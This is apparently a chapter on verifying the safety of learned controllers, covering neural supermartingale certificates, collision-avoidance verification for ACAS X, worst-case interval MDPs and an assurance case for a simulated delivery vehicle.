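V loses at least a fixed amount ε per step on average and can't go below zero, so the robot can't wander forever. A run takes at most 1/ε steps on average before the robot reaches the target or V reaches λ. The robot therefore reaches its target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

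### A walk with a known answer

Suppose a simpler robot moves along a line of numbered squares. It starts on square 3, succeeds at 0 and fails at 10. Each step takes it down one square with probability 2/3 and up one with probability 1/3. Let V(x) = 2ˣ. From square x, the expected value after one step is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 2^{x-1} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 2^{x+1} = 2^x$$

so V never rises on average. It starts at 8 and has to reach 1,024 for the robot to fail, so the probability of failure is at most 8/1,024, which is 1/128 or 0.78%. (Dividing V by 8 would make it start at 1 and give the same bound.)

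The exact probability is 7/1,023, or 0.68%. The bound is slightly too high because the argument counts successful runs as contributing zero, but 2ˣ is 1 at the target, square 0. Using 2ˣ − 1 instead gives the exact answer, because it is 0 at the target, 7 at the start and 1,023 at square 10.

Neither function strictly decreases in expectation, so they bound the probability of failure but don't prove that the robot ever reaches square 0. The function 1.9ˣ decreases by about 1.6% per step on average, so it does both, but its bound on the probability of failure is weaker, at 1.12%.

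Žikelić and colleagues proved a tighter bound for functions that shrink on average by a factor γ per step. If the robot needs at least N steps to reach a wall, the probability of failure is at most γᴺ/λ. For 1.9ˣ and the seven steps from square 3 to square 10, this lowers the bound from 1.12% to 1.00%. The theorem is sound, but the gain in the nine rooms would be far smaller than in their illustration, where the guarantee rises from 99% to 99.87% with λ = 100. That figure assumes N is about 200, and 200 steps of 0.1 units would cover 20 units in a building only 3 units wide.

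### Training and checking a neural certificate

Nobody can write down V by hand for the robot in the nine rooms, so a second neural network represents it. Ordinary reinforcement learning first produces a policy. A program called the learner then trains V on a sample of states while adjusting the policy. It penalises V for being above 1 at a starting state, for being below λ in a wall, and for falling too little on average over sampled next positions. The network's last layer ensures that V is never negative.

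Good results on sampled states don't guarantee good results on the states in between. A second program, the verifier, covers those states with a grid in which every position is within a distance τ of some grid point. The verifier relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If V has a Lipschitz constant of 5, moving the robot by 0.01 changes V by at most 0.05.

Let L_V, L_π and L_f be the Lipschitz constants of V, the policy and the function f. Moving from a grid point to a nearby position changes V by at most L_V τ. It also changes the expected next value of V by at most L_V L_f (1 + L_π) τ, because the robot starts from a different place and the policy may choose a different action. It is therefore enough to check, at each grid point x̃, that

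$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[V(f(\tilde x,\pi(\tilde x),\omega))\big] < V(\tilde x) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_V\big(L_f(L_\pi+1)+1\big)$$

With L_V = 5 and the other two constants set to 1 for illustration, K is 15. If τ is 0.01, V has to fall by more than 0.15 at each of about 90,000 grid points. Halving τ halves the required fall but quadruples the number of points. In a six-dimensional system, halving τ would multiply the number of points by 64.

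For the start and safety conditions, the verifier computes a range for V over each grid cell by passing intervals through the network layer by layer. When any check fails, the verifier returns the points where it failed as counterexamples. The learner adds them to its training states and tries again, until the verifier accepts or time runs out. Acceptance is a proof, provided that f and the noise distribution are correct. A rejected policy may still be safe, because the grid check is stricter than the original conditions.

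### Combining the rooms

Žikelić and colleagues first applied this procedure to the whole journey, and it gave no guarantee. The policy trained for the full route sometimes hit a wall. They then divided the journey into shorter tasks, such as going from the middle of one room to the middle of the next, and allowed up to four hours for each. The tasks that passed had guaranteed success probabilities between 57.7% and 75.1%. Other tasks failed, so the simplest route, through the bottom right room, had no certificate.

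The guarantees for consecutive tasks multiply because each certificate holds wherever in its starting region the previous task left the robot. The program works through the rooms in order and keeps the highest product for each. The successful route had three stages, with guarantees of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to about 33%.

A guarantee of 33% would be useless for a real robot. But 33% is only a lower bound, and the runs the paper plots for this route never touch a wall, so much of the shortfall probably comes from the proof method. Simulated runs would very likely give a higher estimate, but only for the length of time simulated.

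### Higher guarantees since 2023

The difficulty comes partly from how steeply V has to rise. For a guarantee of 99.9999%, λ is one million. If a wall is 0.4 units from the start, V has to climb from 1 to 1,000,000 over that distance, which requires a Lipschitz constant of at least about 2.5 million and an impossibly fine grid.

In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) trained the network to represent the logarithm of V instead. The logarithm only has to rise from 0 to 13.8, so a Lipschitz constant of about 35 could be enough. In the walk, this replaces the steep curve 2ˣ with a straight line. The expected-decrease condition becomes somewhat harder to meet, but in practice the gentler slope more than makes up for it. They also computed tighter Lipschitz bounds and refined the grid only where a finer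 one could help. They verified policies on their test systems at success probabilities of up to 99.9999%.

Other work extends certificates to more systems and requirements. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) covers systems that change continuously instead of in steps, and its guarantee includes staying in the target after reaching it. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) addresses a broad class of requirements on infinite runs, such as returning to a charging point again and again. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) deals with models whose probabilities depend on parameters. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) links certificates to the estimates of future reward used in reinforcement learning, and *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) addresses monitoring during operation.

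### Staying safe forever when the noise distribution is unknown

Checking the expected decrease requires the distribution of the noise, but engineers often have only a record of past disturbances. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) gives a method that works from such a record. The method assumes that f is known and continuous, that the noise at each step is independent and follows the same distribution, and that the set of possible noise values is known and bounded. The safe region must also be bounded and include its edge.

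The method relies on a theorem about robustly invariant sets, which are sets of states that no possible noise value can make the system leave. The theorem is that some starting state has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe region contains such a set.

One direction is immediate, since a system that starts in a robustly invariant set never leaves it. For the other, let s(x) be the probability of staying safe forever from state x, and suppose that its highest value is above zero. The value of s at any safe state is the average of its values over the possible next states, counting unsafe ones as zero. At a state where s is highest, this average equals the maximum, so the next state also has the maximum value with probability 1. The system therefore moves only among states where s is highest and never becomes unsafe, so the maximum is 1.

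That still allows exceptions of probability zero. Suppose some noise value led out of the set of best states. Because f is continuous, nearby noise values would also lead out, and together they have positive probability, which contradicts the previous step. So no noise value leads out, and the set is robustly invariant.

The theorem implies that a system without such a set has zero probability of staying safe forever. Suppose the walk has no target, and a robot on square 0 stays there whenever it would have stepped down. The robot still drifts downward, but from any square a long enough series of upward steps takes it to square 10. No robustly invariant set therefore exists below 10, and the probability of avoiding square 10 forever is zero. The earlier risk was as low as 0.68% only because the run ended at square 0.

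Wu and colleagues use the theorem to split the problem in two. Their program first computes a robustly invariant set, for which it needs only f and the range of the noise. It then uses recorded noise values to fit a function that should grow by a fixed factor at every step until the system enters that set. If this takes at most K steps, and each step succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, the system stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. The required number of noise samples is

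$$M \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + c\Big)$$

where c is the number of adjustable values in the fit and δ is the chance of a misleading sample. With ε = 0.03, δ = 0.001 and 16 adjustable values, 1,528 samples are enough.

In one two-dimensional example, the largest robustly invariant set covered 10% of the safe region, and an analysis that allowed for every possible noise value could not certify anything beyond it. The sampled method certified 87%. Its guarantee was 0.97 for states with K = 1 and fell to 0.63 for states with K = 15. The group's earlier method for limited periods covered almost the whole safe region, but its guarantee fell below 0.05 after 100 steps. On all nine test systems, the largest with six dimensions, the sampled method certified more of the safe region at a probability of 0.8 than either worst-case method.

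The implementation handles only systems described by polynomials, which excludes most neural-network policies as they stand. The certificate also depends on the assumed range of the noise, because a disturbance outside that range can push the system out of the invariant set. Assuming a wider range is safer, but an invariant set may then not exist.

### A wet floor that the robot can't detect

All these proofs assume that the policy acts on the true state. The expected decrease in V has to hold in every true state, including states that differ only in ways the policy can't see. A policy with limited sensors takes the same action in states that look alike to it, and that action may lower V in one and raise it in another.

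Suppose the floor in the walk is dry in 80% of runs and wet in the other 20%, and the robot can't tell which. It steps down with probability 3/4 on a dry floor and 1/3 on a wet one, so it fails in about 0.04% of runs on a dry floor and 88% on a wet one, or 17.6% overall. A designer who pools the first steps of many runs finds that the robot steps down with probability 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 2/3, as before, and would wrongly conclude from the function 2ˣ that the failure rate is at most 0.78%.

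The pooled figure is correct for the first step. But a wet floor stays wet for the whole run, and on a wet floor 2ˣ rises by half at each step on average. If the floor were made wet or dry at random before each step, independently of the past, the pooled figure would apply to every step and the bound would hold.

An analyst could add the floor to the state and look for a V that depends on both. But the risk on the wet floor is 88%, so no valid certificate could give a bound below that. A better policy might infer the floor's condition from the robot's recent steps, but the certificate would then have to cover the policy's memory or belief as well. In *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, Jing and Nakahira (2025) cite earlier certificates over beliefs and estimated states, which require known dynamics, and propose one that doesn't.

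### A certificate for partly unknown dynamics

Jing and Nakahira consider a controller that learns from recorded driving. The human drivers could see how slippery the road was, but the sensors didn't record it. No amount of this data reveals the full dynamics, and the observed success rates can mislead. In their smallest example, an action is always safe in one hidden condition and safe with probability 0.1 in the other, and the conditions are equally likely. The people in the records never took the action in the dangerous condition, so it looks perfectly safe. A controller that can't see the condition would stay safe with probability only 0.55. (This bias is called confounding, and the hospital case examines it.)

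Their certificate works with the probability of staying safe, so it requires an expected value not to fall, where a supermartingale's must not rise. It starts from a reference policy π. Let Q(x, t, u) be the probability of staying safe until the last step, H, if the controller takes action u in observed state x at time t and then follows π. The controller may take u only if

$$Q(x,t,u) \ge \mathbb{E}_{u' \sim \pi}\big[Q(x,t,u')\big]$$

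If π chooses with equal probability between an action with Q = 0.95 and one with Q = 0.85, the average is 0.90 and only the safer action passes. At least one action always passes, because the best action can't be worse than the average. As long as the controller follows this rule, the probability of staying safe does not fall on average from one step to the next. If that probability starts above 1 − ε under the reference policy, at least a proportion 1 − ε of runs stays safe through step H.

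The controller takes the permitted action closest to the one it would choose for performance. This resembles a shield. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019), for example, describes a shield that overrides a learned policy with a backup controller.

The guarantee covers H steps, not unlimited time. It also makes the strong assumption that, given the current observed state, the hidden variable is independent of all earlier states, actions and hidden values. This holds if the floor becomes wet or dry at random before each step, but not if it stays wet for a whole run. The certificate also wouldn't cover Jing and Nakahira's motivating example, a child who suddenly emerges from behind a bus, unless the observed state already included what earlier sensor readings reveal about her, because a child who is hidden now was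 probably hidden a moment ago.

The test used a simulated car that had to obey a changing speed limit for 10 steps with probability at least 0.8. Slipperiness varied at random with the car's position and weakened braking and acceleration. Over 100 simulations of 100 runs each, the new controller met the target, but a standard method that took its probabilities directly from the recorded driving did not.

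The new controller had an advantage because the simulation gave it an unbiased estimate of Q. In practice, an engineer would have to learn Q from the misleading records. Jing and Nakahira describe one way to do this, which requires recording an additional variable that carries the whole effect of the action on the next state. The experiment didn't test learning Q from records, so it doesn't show how large the error in Q can be before the guarantee fails.

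## Aircraft collision avoidance: when the other pilot's behaviour has no known probability

An aircraft has to cope with random noise, as the robot in the nine rooms did, but also with other aircraft, whose pilots may climb, descend or turn with no known probability. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, although their onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, had given instructions to both crews. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, cite the accident as evidence that the fixed rules of TCAS handle unexpected pilot responses poorly.

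The US Federal Aviation Administration has led development of a successor, ACAS X, which represents pilots' behaviour with probabilities. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also order turns. Both aim to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically.

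### A table computed from a model

ACAS X looks up its advisories in a table of scores, which the designers computed from an MDP rather than by trial and error. In the early version that von Essen and Giannakopoulou analysed, the climb rate of the intruder (the other aircraft) changes at random every second, with a standard deviation of 3 ft/s. A pilot who receives a new advisory to climb or descend starts to follow it with probability 1/6 each second.

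Dynamic programming fills in the table backwards from the moment when the aircraft pass each other. With t seconds left, the score of advisory a in state s is

$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'} Q_{t-1}(s',a')$$

Here r includes small penalties for alerting the pilot or reversing an earlier advisory. Q₀ is a large penalty if the aircraft are in a near mid-air collision and zero otherwise. The driving program at the intersection had to estimate a similar Q from many runs, but here the model gives the probabilities, so no runs are needed.

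Some of the advice depends heavily on the assumption that the intruder moves randomly. For example, if two aircraft are flying level at the same height, the system waits a long time before issuing an advisory, because random drift will probably separate them and make it clearer which way to go.

The table requires an exact state, which sensors cannot supply. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how ACAS Xu handles this. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy readings, produces several candidate states sᵢ with weights b(sᵢ), and the system picks the advisory with the highest weighted score:

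$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i b(s_i)\,Q(s_i,a)$$

Suppose one candidate, with weight 0.9, has the intruder on a harmless path, and another, with weight 0.1, has it on a collision course. Issuing no advisory scores 0 in the first and −20 in the second, a weighted average of −2. A turn scores −1 in both, so the system orders the turn even though the intruder is probably harmless. This is the QMDP approximation again, so the scores don't count a better sensor view as a benefit of a manoeuvre.

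The ACAS Xu table for turns has 120 million states and five possible advisories: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side. Its 600 million scores, one for each advisory in each state, take up over 2 GB, which is too much for certified aircraft computers. Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4 MB neural network to reproduce the scores. With ordinary training, the network preserved only 72–74% of the turning advisories, because small errors often changed which advisory ranked highest. Penalising such errors more heavily raised the figure to 90–94%.

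A later version divides the work among 45 smaller networks. These networks learned by imitating the table, not by trial and error, but like many reinforcement learning policies, they take a state as input and output a score for each action. They have become a standard test for methods of verifying learned policies.

### Checking the table against a random intruder

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou used probabilistic model checking to calculate how often the early system would fail against the kind of intruder it was designed for. From the worst starting state, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 6.92 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 1,400. When they considered only cases in which the pilot always responded at once, it fell to 2.30 × 10⁻⁸. Nearly all the risk in the model therefore came from the pilot responding slowly or not at all.

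They also examined how a collision could happen even when the pilot responds promptly. In one of the most likely cases, the protected aircraft is climbing from below and would pass well above the intruder, so the system issues no advisory. Then the intruder begins to climb too. The system orders the protected aircraft to descend just as the intruder's climb rate starts to fall, and the aircraft end up 100 ft apart. A random walk rarely produces this sequence, which is one reason the collision probability is low. An intruder pilot who sees the other aircraft and changes course twice might produce it more often.

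The calculation covers every state of a grid, but real aircraft move between grid points. For a typical mix of dangerous encounters, the estimated risk was 4.85 × 10⁻⁴ on one grid and 2.90 × 10⁻⁴ on a much finer one. A simulation without a grid gave about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ over 38.8 million runs. The coarse grid overstated the risk here, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou do not prove that it always does. All three estimates use the same random intruder, so their rough agreement is not evidence that real pilots behave that way.

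### Proofs about aircraft that may manoeuvre freely

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) checks the table without assigning probabilities to the pilots' behaviour. It uses a hybrid system, which is a model that combines continuous motion with discrete decisions, such as a change of advisory. In the model, the intruder flies in a straight line, while the pilot of the protected aircraft may follow an advisory in any permitted way.

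Suppose both aircraft are level at the same height and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft/s. The slowest response allowed in the model is to accelerate upward at a quarter of gravity until the climb rate reaches 25 ft/s. This takes 3.1 seconds, and the aircraft gains 100 ft after about 5.6 seconds. If the pilot responds immediately, the advisory is safe as long as the aircraft take longer than that to come within 500 ft of each other horizontally. Every other allowed response takes the protected aircraft at least as high, so this calculation covers them all.

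The team proved general formulas for such safe regions with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. They then compared the formulas with the real table at all 648.6 billion grid points. With a 3-second pilot delay, 97.7% of the points were either safe or impossible to make safe with any other advisory. At the remaining 2.3%, or about 15 billion points, a different advisory would have improved the outcome. These are percentages of grid points, many of which may hardly ever occur in flight.

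In one counterexample, the protected aircraft is climbing at 3,000 ft/min towards an intruder that is 1,200 ft above it and descending at the same rate. They are 22 seconds from meeting horizontally. Without an advisory, they would cross altitudes and pass about 1,000 ft apart. The table's advisory is "do not climb". The protected aircraft levels off after gaining about 155 ft, the intruder descends about 1,110 ft, and they meet 67 ft apart. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, which the ACAS X developers began improving.

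Many of the other counterexamples may be false alarms, because the proof assumes that the pilot follows one advisory forever, whereas ACAS X would often correct it a few seconds later.

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) models the encounter as a game in which the intruder can also manoeuvre, changing its vertical acceleration at any time, up to a limit c. The protected aircraft cannot observe that acceleration, so it has to choose a response that works against every acceleration the intruder could use. If an acceleration a would be enough against an intruder flying straight, the winning response is a + c, because the intruder can cancel out at most c, which leaves at least a.

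If a is a quarter of gravity and the intruder can accelerate just as hard, the pilot needs half of gravity, twice what the ordinary advisory assumes. The proof therefore requires an aircraft capable of a + c, and no such guarantee is possible against a more manoeuvrable intruder. A separate proof covers limited changes in the horizontal approach. Both proofs show that a safe response exists after a suitable advisory, but neither establishes whether the ACAS X table issues such advisories or whether pilots respond strongly enough.

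In *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues evaluated Run 15, the final version of the system, without assuming particular values for the accelerations. Cleaveland and colleagues point out that this method can be used only if the intruder's sequence of manoeuvres is known in advance.

### Checking the network one decision at a time

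Other methods examine the neural network alone, without modelling how the aircraft move. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied one to the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each network has 300 hidden units, and each unit outputs either its input or zero, whichever is larger. Once we know which units output zero, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to solve, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, too many to try. Reluplex treats the network as a set of constraints, adds the constraint that the desired property is false, and searches for an input that satisfies them all. It considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to. If no such input exists, the property holds.

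The team tested ten properties. One property, that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead under specified conditions, held for all 42 networks tested. Another, on the score of "clear of conflict" for a distant, slow intruder, held for 41 networks after about 110 hours of computing, and the search ran out of time on the other four. A third property failed on one network. With a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the network should have continued that turn or reported no conflict, but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. The team planned to retrain the network.

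Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, so even its positive results were not fully rigorous proofs. Newer tools are faster. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues report that many tools take similar times on an ACAS Xu property but differ widely on networks trained by reinforcement learning. Methods that calculate a range for each layer's output were consistently faster than exact solvers on those networks as the number of checks grew.

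Some tools map all the inputs that lead to an unsafe decision instead of looking for a single example. For a vertical collision avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. RF-ProVe, a method based partly on sampling, covered 90.5% of the unsafe inputs in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. This is useful for finding places to retrain, but it cannot prove safety because it misses 9.5% of the unsafe inputs.

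All these comparisons concern what Marzari and colleagues call step-wise verification, which checks whether any input in a given set can produce a forbidden output. Multi-step verification checks the stricter "always" claim that the network and its surroundings together never reach an unsafe state.

A network can pass the first kind of check every second and still cause a collision. Suppose the property is "always turn when the intruder is straight ahead", and the network alternates between commanding strong left and strong right turns. The heading swings 3 degrees one way and then 3 degrees back, so the aircraft flies almost straight into the intruder even though the network satisfies the property at every step. According to the survey, no standard benchmark exists for comparing multi-step tools.

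### The network and the aircraft together

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft as one system. To make the networks' task as easy as possible, they assumed perfect sensors, instant turns, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight. Their program rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the network, so that it has finitely many inputs to test. The program starts from the collision states, divided into about 1.27 million groups, and works backwards one second at a time. At each step it keeps only the earlier states from which the network would have issued the required advisory. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are still out of range of each other, it has found a path to a collision.

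The program usually found a path to a near mid-air collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed such paths with the original networks, without rounding, and near mid-air collisions still occurred. In one case, the protected aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster intruder approaching from behind when the network turned it back. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, as the intruder's bearing jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values represent the same direction, but the network treated them as far apart.

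Simulation is poor at finding such cases. In batches of 1.5 million random encounters between aircraft at the same height, an average of 17 per batch ended in a near mid-air collision. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million encounters. In the failures simulation found in this second group, the protected aircraft never flew faster than 343 ft/s, but the backward search found a failure at 964 ft/s.

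Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a narrower range of conditions, with the protected aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies to the system with rounding, checked once per second, not to the original networks. They suggest that a certified system could include the rounding step, which would probably reduce performance slightly.

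If every advisory the network can issue in a proved safe region keeps the aircraft inside that region, checking single decisions is enough to establish safety for unlimited time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies this idea to networks that give vertical advisories. For level flight, the check succeeded in about 20 minutes for each of two previous advisories, "do not climb" and "do not descend". Elsewhere, it found an unsafe reversal, in which the network followed an order to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more with an order to descend at that rate.

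Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved similar networks safe for aircraft whose motion stays within set limits. When they relaxed the limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead aims to bound the probability of failure.

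### Between a known probability and a free choice

Suppose a particular manoeuvre by the intruder has a 20% chance of causing a collision if the protected aircraft holds its course, and no collision occurs without the manoeuvre. If pilots make this manoeuvre in 1% of such encounters, the collision risk is 1% × 20%, or 0.2%. If the probability of the manoeuvre is unknown but at most 5%, the risk could be as high as 1%. If the intruder may choose freely, the guaranteed upper bound on the risk is 20%, because the intruder could make the manoeuvre every time.

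An interval MDP can represent all three cases. An imaginary opponent chooses any transition probabilities that lie within the given limits and add up to 1. Having to add up to 1 can narrow the limits. In an example from Badings and colleagues, there are two possible next states, one with probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and the other between 0.2 and 0.4. Since the second probability is at most 0.4, the first must be at least 0.6.

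Worst-case value iteration, also called robust value iteration, calculates the best policy against this opponent. Let V₀ be 1 in collision states and 0 everywhere else. In every state where the encounter is still going on, the program repeats the update

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \min_a \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V_k(s')$$

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of distributions within the limits. After k updates, V is the worst-case probability of a collision within k steps under the best policy. The inner maximum is easy to compute. The program gives every next state its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper limits.

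Now suppose the protected aircraft can also climb, which carries a collision risk of 0.4% whatever the intruder does. The best advice then depends on what the analyst knows about the manoeuvre:

| Probability of the manoeuvre | Worst-case risk if holding course | Risk if climbing | Better advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.4% | Hold course |
| Anywhere from 0 to 0.05 | 1% | 0.4% | Climb |
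| Intruder chooses freely | 20% | 0.4% | Climb |

The worst-case risk depends on whether the probability limit applies to a whole encounter or to each second. Suppose the intruder can make the manoeuvre at most once, but may begin it in any of ten seconds, with a probability of up to 0.05 in each. If the aircraft holds its course throughout, the worst-case risk is 1% after one second, 1.95% after two and 8% after ten.

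The usual calculation also lets the opponent choose new values in every state, independently of the others. Researchers call this assumption rectangularity, and it keeps the calculation fast but can make the result too pessimistic. Suppose a collision requires the intruder to climb in one second and not climb in the next, as in von Essen and Giannakopoulou's example. If the probability of climbing lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the opponent can choose 0.8 for the first second and 0.2 for the next, which gives a risk of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If the pilot has one fixed probability q of climbing, the risk is q(1 − q), which is never more than 25%. (A finite list of possible models, only one of which is true, is a related problem that arises with finite-state controllers.)

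### The dispute over worst-case assumptions

Cleaveland and colleagues argue for worst-case analysis because the two pilots decide independently. Both want to avoid a collision, but their manoeuvres may conflict, and from the cockpit this can look the same as a hostile intruder. Cleaveland and colleagues also call it implausible to model the intruder as a random walk. Probabilities for sensor noise and differences in pilot performance may be unreliable too. Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, in *Modelling and Simulation of Intrinsic Uncertainties in Validation of Collision Avoidance Systems*, find that existing validation methods reflect both only to a limited extent. A proof that holds for every permitted manoeuvre needs no such probabilities for the intruder, and it covers behaviour that nobody thought to simulate.

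The objection to worst-case analysis is that a system can fail it because of behaviour that never occurs. Bak and Tran note that a faster, hostile intruder can clearly defeat the system, so classifying it as safe or unsafe would be a poor measure of its value. Developers have instead compared the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system across many simulated encounters. By that measure, a system may be worth having even if it occasionally causes a collision. Planning for the worst case can also produce worse advice. In the table above, climbing is the better choice against a free intruder, but it doubles the risk if pilots make the manoeuvre 1% of the time.

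Limits on the intruder's behaviour make the worst case more reasonable, but they need justification. An aircraft's maximum acceleration follows from its design, whereas how often pilots make a certain manoeuvre has to be estimated from records of encounters, few of which may be comparable. If 59 comparable encounters include no such manoeuvre, its probability is at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, and the better advice is still to climb. After 149 comparable encounters without the manoeuvre, the limit falls below 0.02 and holding course becomes the better advice. If the intruder were assumed to choose freely, the advice would be to climb however many encounters the records contained.

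## A simulated delivery vehicle and its written safety argument

The methods in the aircraft case produced several separate results. Anyone deciding whether a system may operate has to combine such results, check that their assumptions fit the intended use, and identify what none of them covers. Engineers write this reasoning down in an assurance case, or safety case. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) works through this process for a simulated delivery vehicle and includes enough test figures for readers to check how much each figure supports.

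### Claims, evidence and assumptions

In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) treat a safety case as an argument about one stated use and environment. Evidence that a vehicle is safe in a warehouse therefore doesn't carry over to a street without further argument.

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Rectangles contain claims, parallelograms explain how smaller claims support a larger one, and rounded boxes give the context, such as the area where the vehicle will drive. A diamond marks a claim that still needs support, which makes gaps easy to find.

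The AMLAS diagram starts from the claim that a machine learning component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment. One branch of the argument covers the component's development and another covers its deployment. The diagram also states the assumption that these requirements are the right ones, and AMLAS leaves the justification of that assumption to the safety case for the whole system.

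### From datasets to plans

AMLAS has six stages, which run alongside the component's development. A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. The method mainly addresses supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have collected and usually labelled beforehand. AMLAS-RL, also from the University of York, adapts it to reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Work in AMLAS | Change in AMLAS-RL |
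|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Decide which safety requirements the component must meet | None |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translate them into terms that machine learning engineers can use | They concern sequences of actions, so they overlap with the requirements for the whole system |
| 3. Data management | Specify and produce datasets for training, testing and verification | A training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan replace the datasets |
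| 4. Model learning | Train candidate models and choose one | The team also designs and records the reward |
| 5. Model verification | Evaluate the chosen model independently | A separate team follows the verification plan |
| 6. Model deployment | Test the component in the full system and log its errors | The log covers sequences of states |

The third stage changes most because a reinforcement learning program generates its own data by acting, and a different policy would visit different states. For a program that classifies skin lesions, a team can collect images, have three experts check each one, and set some aside for verification. For a reinforcement learning program, the team has to specify how it will generate runs, how it will test the result, and how the verification team will look for failures. The developers don't see the verification plan, so they can't tune the policy to pass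 it.

AMLAS requires data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, and Imrie and colleagues apply the same four properties to the simulator. The simulator should reproduce the real dynamics accurately, cover the operating environment completely, and supply sensor readings like those in deployment. Balance depends on the training plan, which should make the policy explore widely and revisit states where necessary. But the reward, which the team designs only in the fourth stage, also affects which states the policy visits. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap between the two stages for future work.

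### The vehicle and its requirements

The vehicle has two driven wheels and has to carry goods to a destination. In each run, the simulator places the vehicle, its destination, one obstacle and eight unsafe zones at random. The zones stand for anything that could gradually damage the goods, such as radiation. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per step.

Sixteen range sensors, one every 22.5 degrees, detect the destination. Another sixteen detect unsafe zones, and sixteen more detect the obstacle. A neural network receives these 48 readings and outputs a speed for each wheel. The readings don't include the remaining energy or the time already spent in unsafe zones, and the network has no memory, so it can't choose a more direct route when energy is low or make the vehicle drive more cautiously after 19 steps in a zone. The policy's task is therefore a POMDP, although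 Imrie and colleagues describe reinforcement learning problems as MDPs.

The vehicle has to meet three safety requirements:

- It reaches its destination before running out of energy with probability at least 0.6.
- It spends no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones.
- It collides with the obstacle with probability at most 0.1.

The 60% figure came from knowledge of the application. The limit of 20 steps came from a HAZOP, a structured review in which specialists examine how a system could deviate from its intended behaviour and what the consequences would be. The reviewers judged that about 20 steps in total could seriously endanger the goods. The collision limit protects the staff who have to recover damaged vehicles.

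The reward only partly matches these requirements. The vehicle earns reward for getting closer to its destination, loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and loses 10 for a collision. (The printed formula subtracts a penalty that is already negative, which would reward collisions, but this is probably a misprint.) The penalty for the twenty-first step in a zone is the same as for the first, so the reward doesn't reflect the limit. To encourage exploration, training runs could also last 500 steps, twice as many as the energy supply allows, so the program could earn reward for progress that a real vehicle would not have the energy to make.

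### What the test runs establish

The developers ran 1,000 internal tests and passed the vehicle to the verification team. That team ran 500 tests with random starting positions and 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also used 5,000 runs to build a Markov chain.

| Evidence | Reached destination | Collided | Average steps in unsafe zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 internal tests | 60.2% | 7.56% | 15.94 |
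| 500 general tests | 60.8% | 5.4% | 15.51 |
| 250 tests starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 7.6% | 23.48 |
| Markov chain built from 5,000 runs | 60.4% | 5.8% | 17.52 |

One entry can't be correct as described, because 7.56% of 1,000 runs is 75.6 runs.

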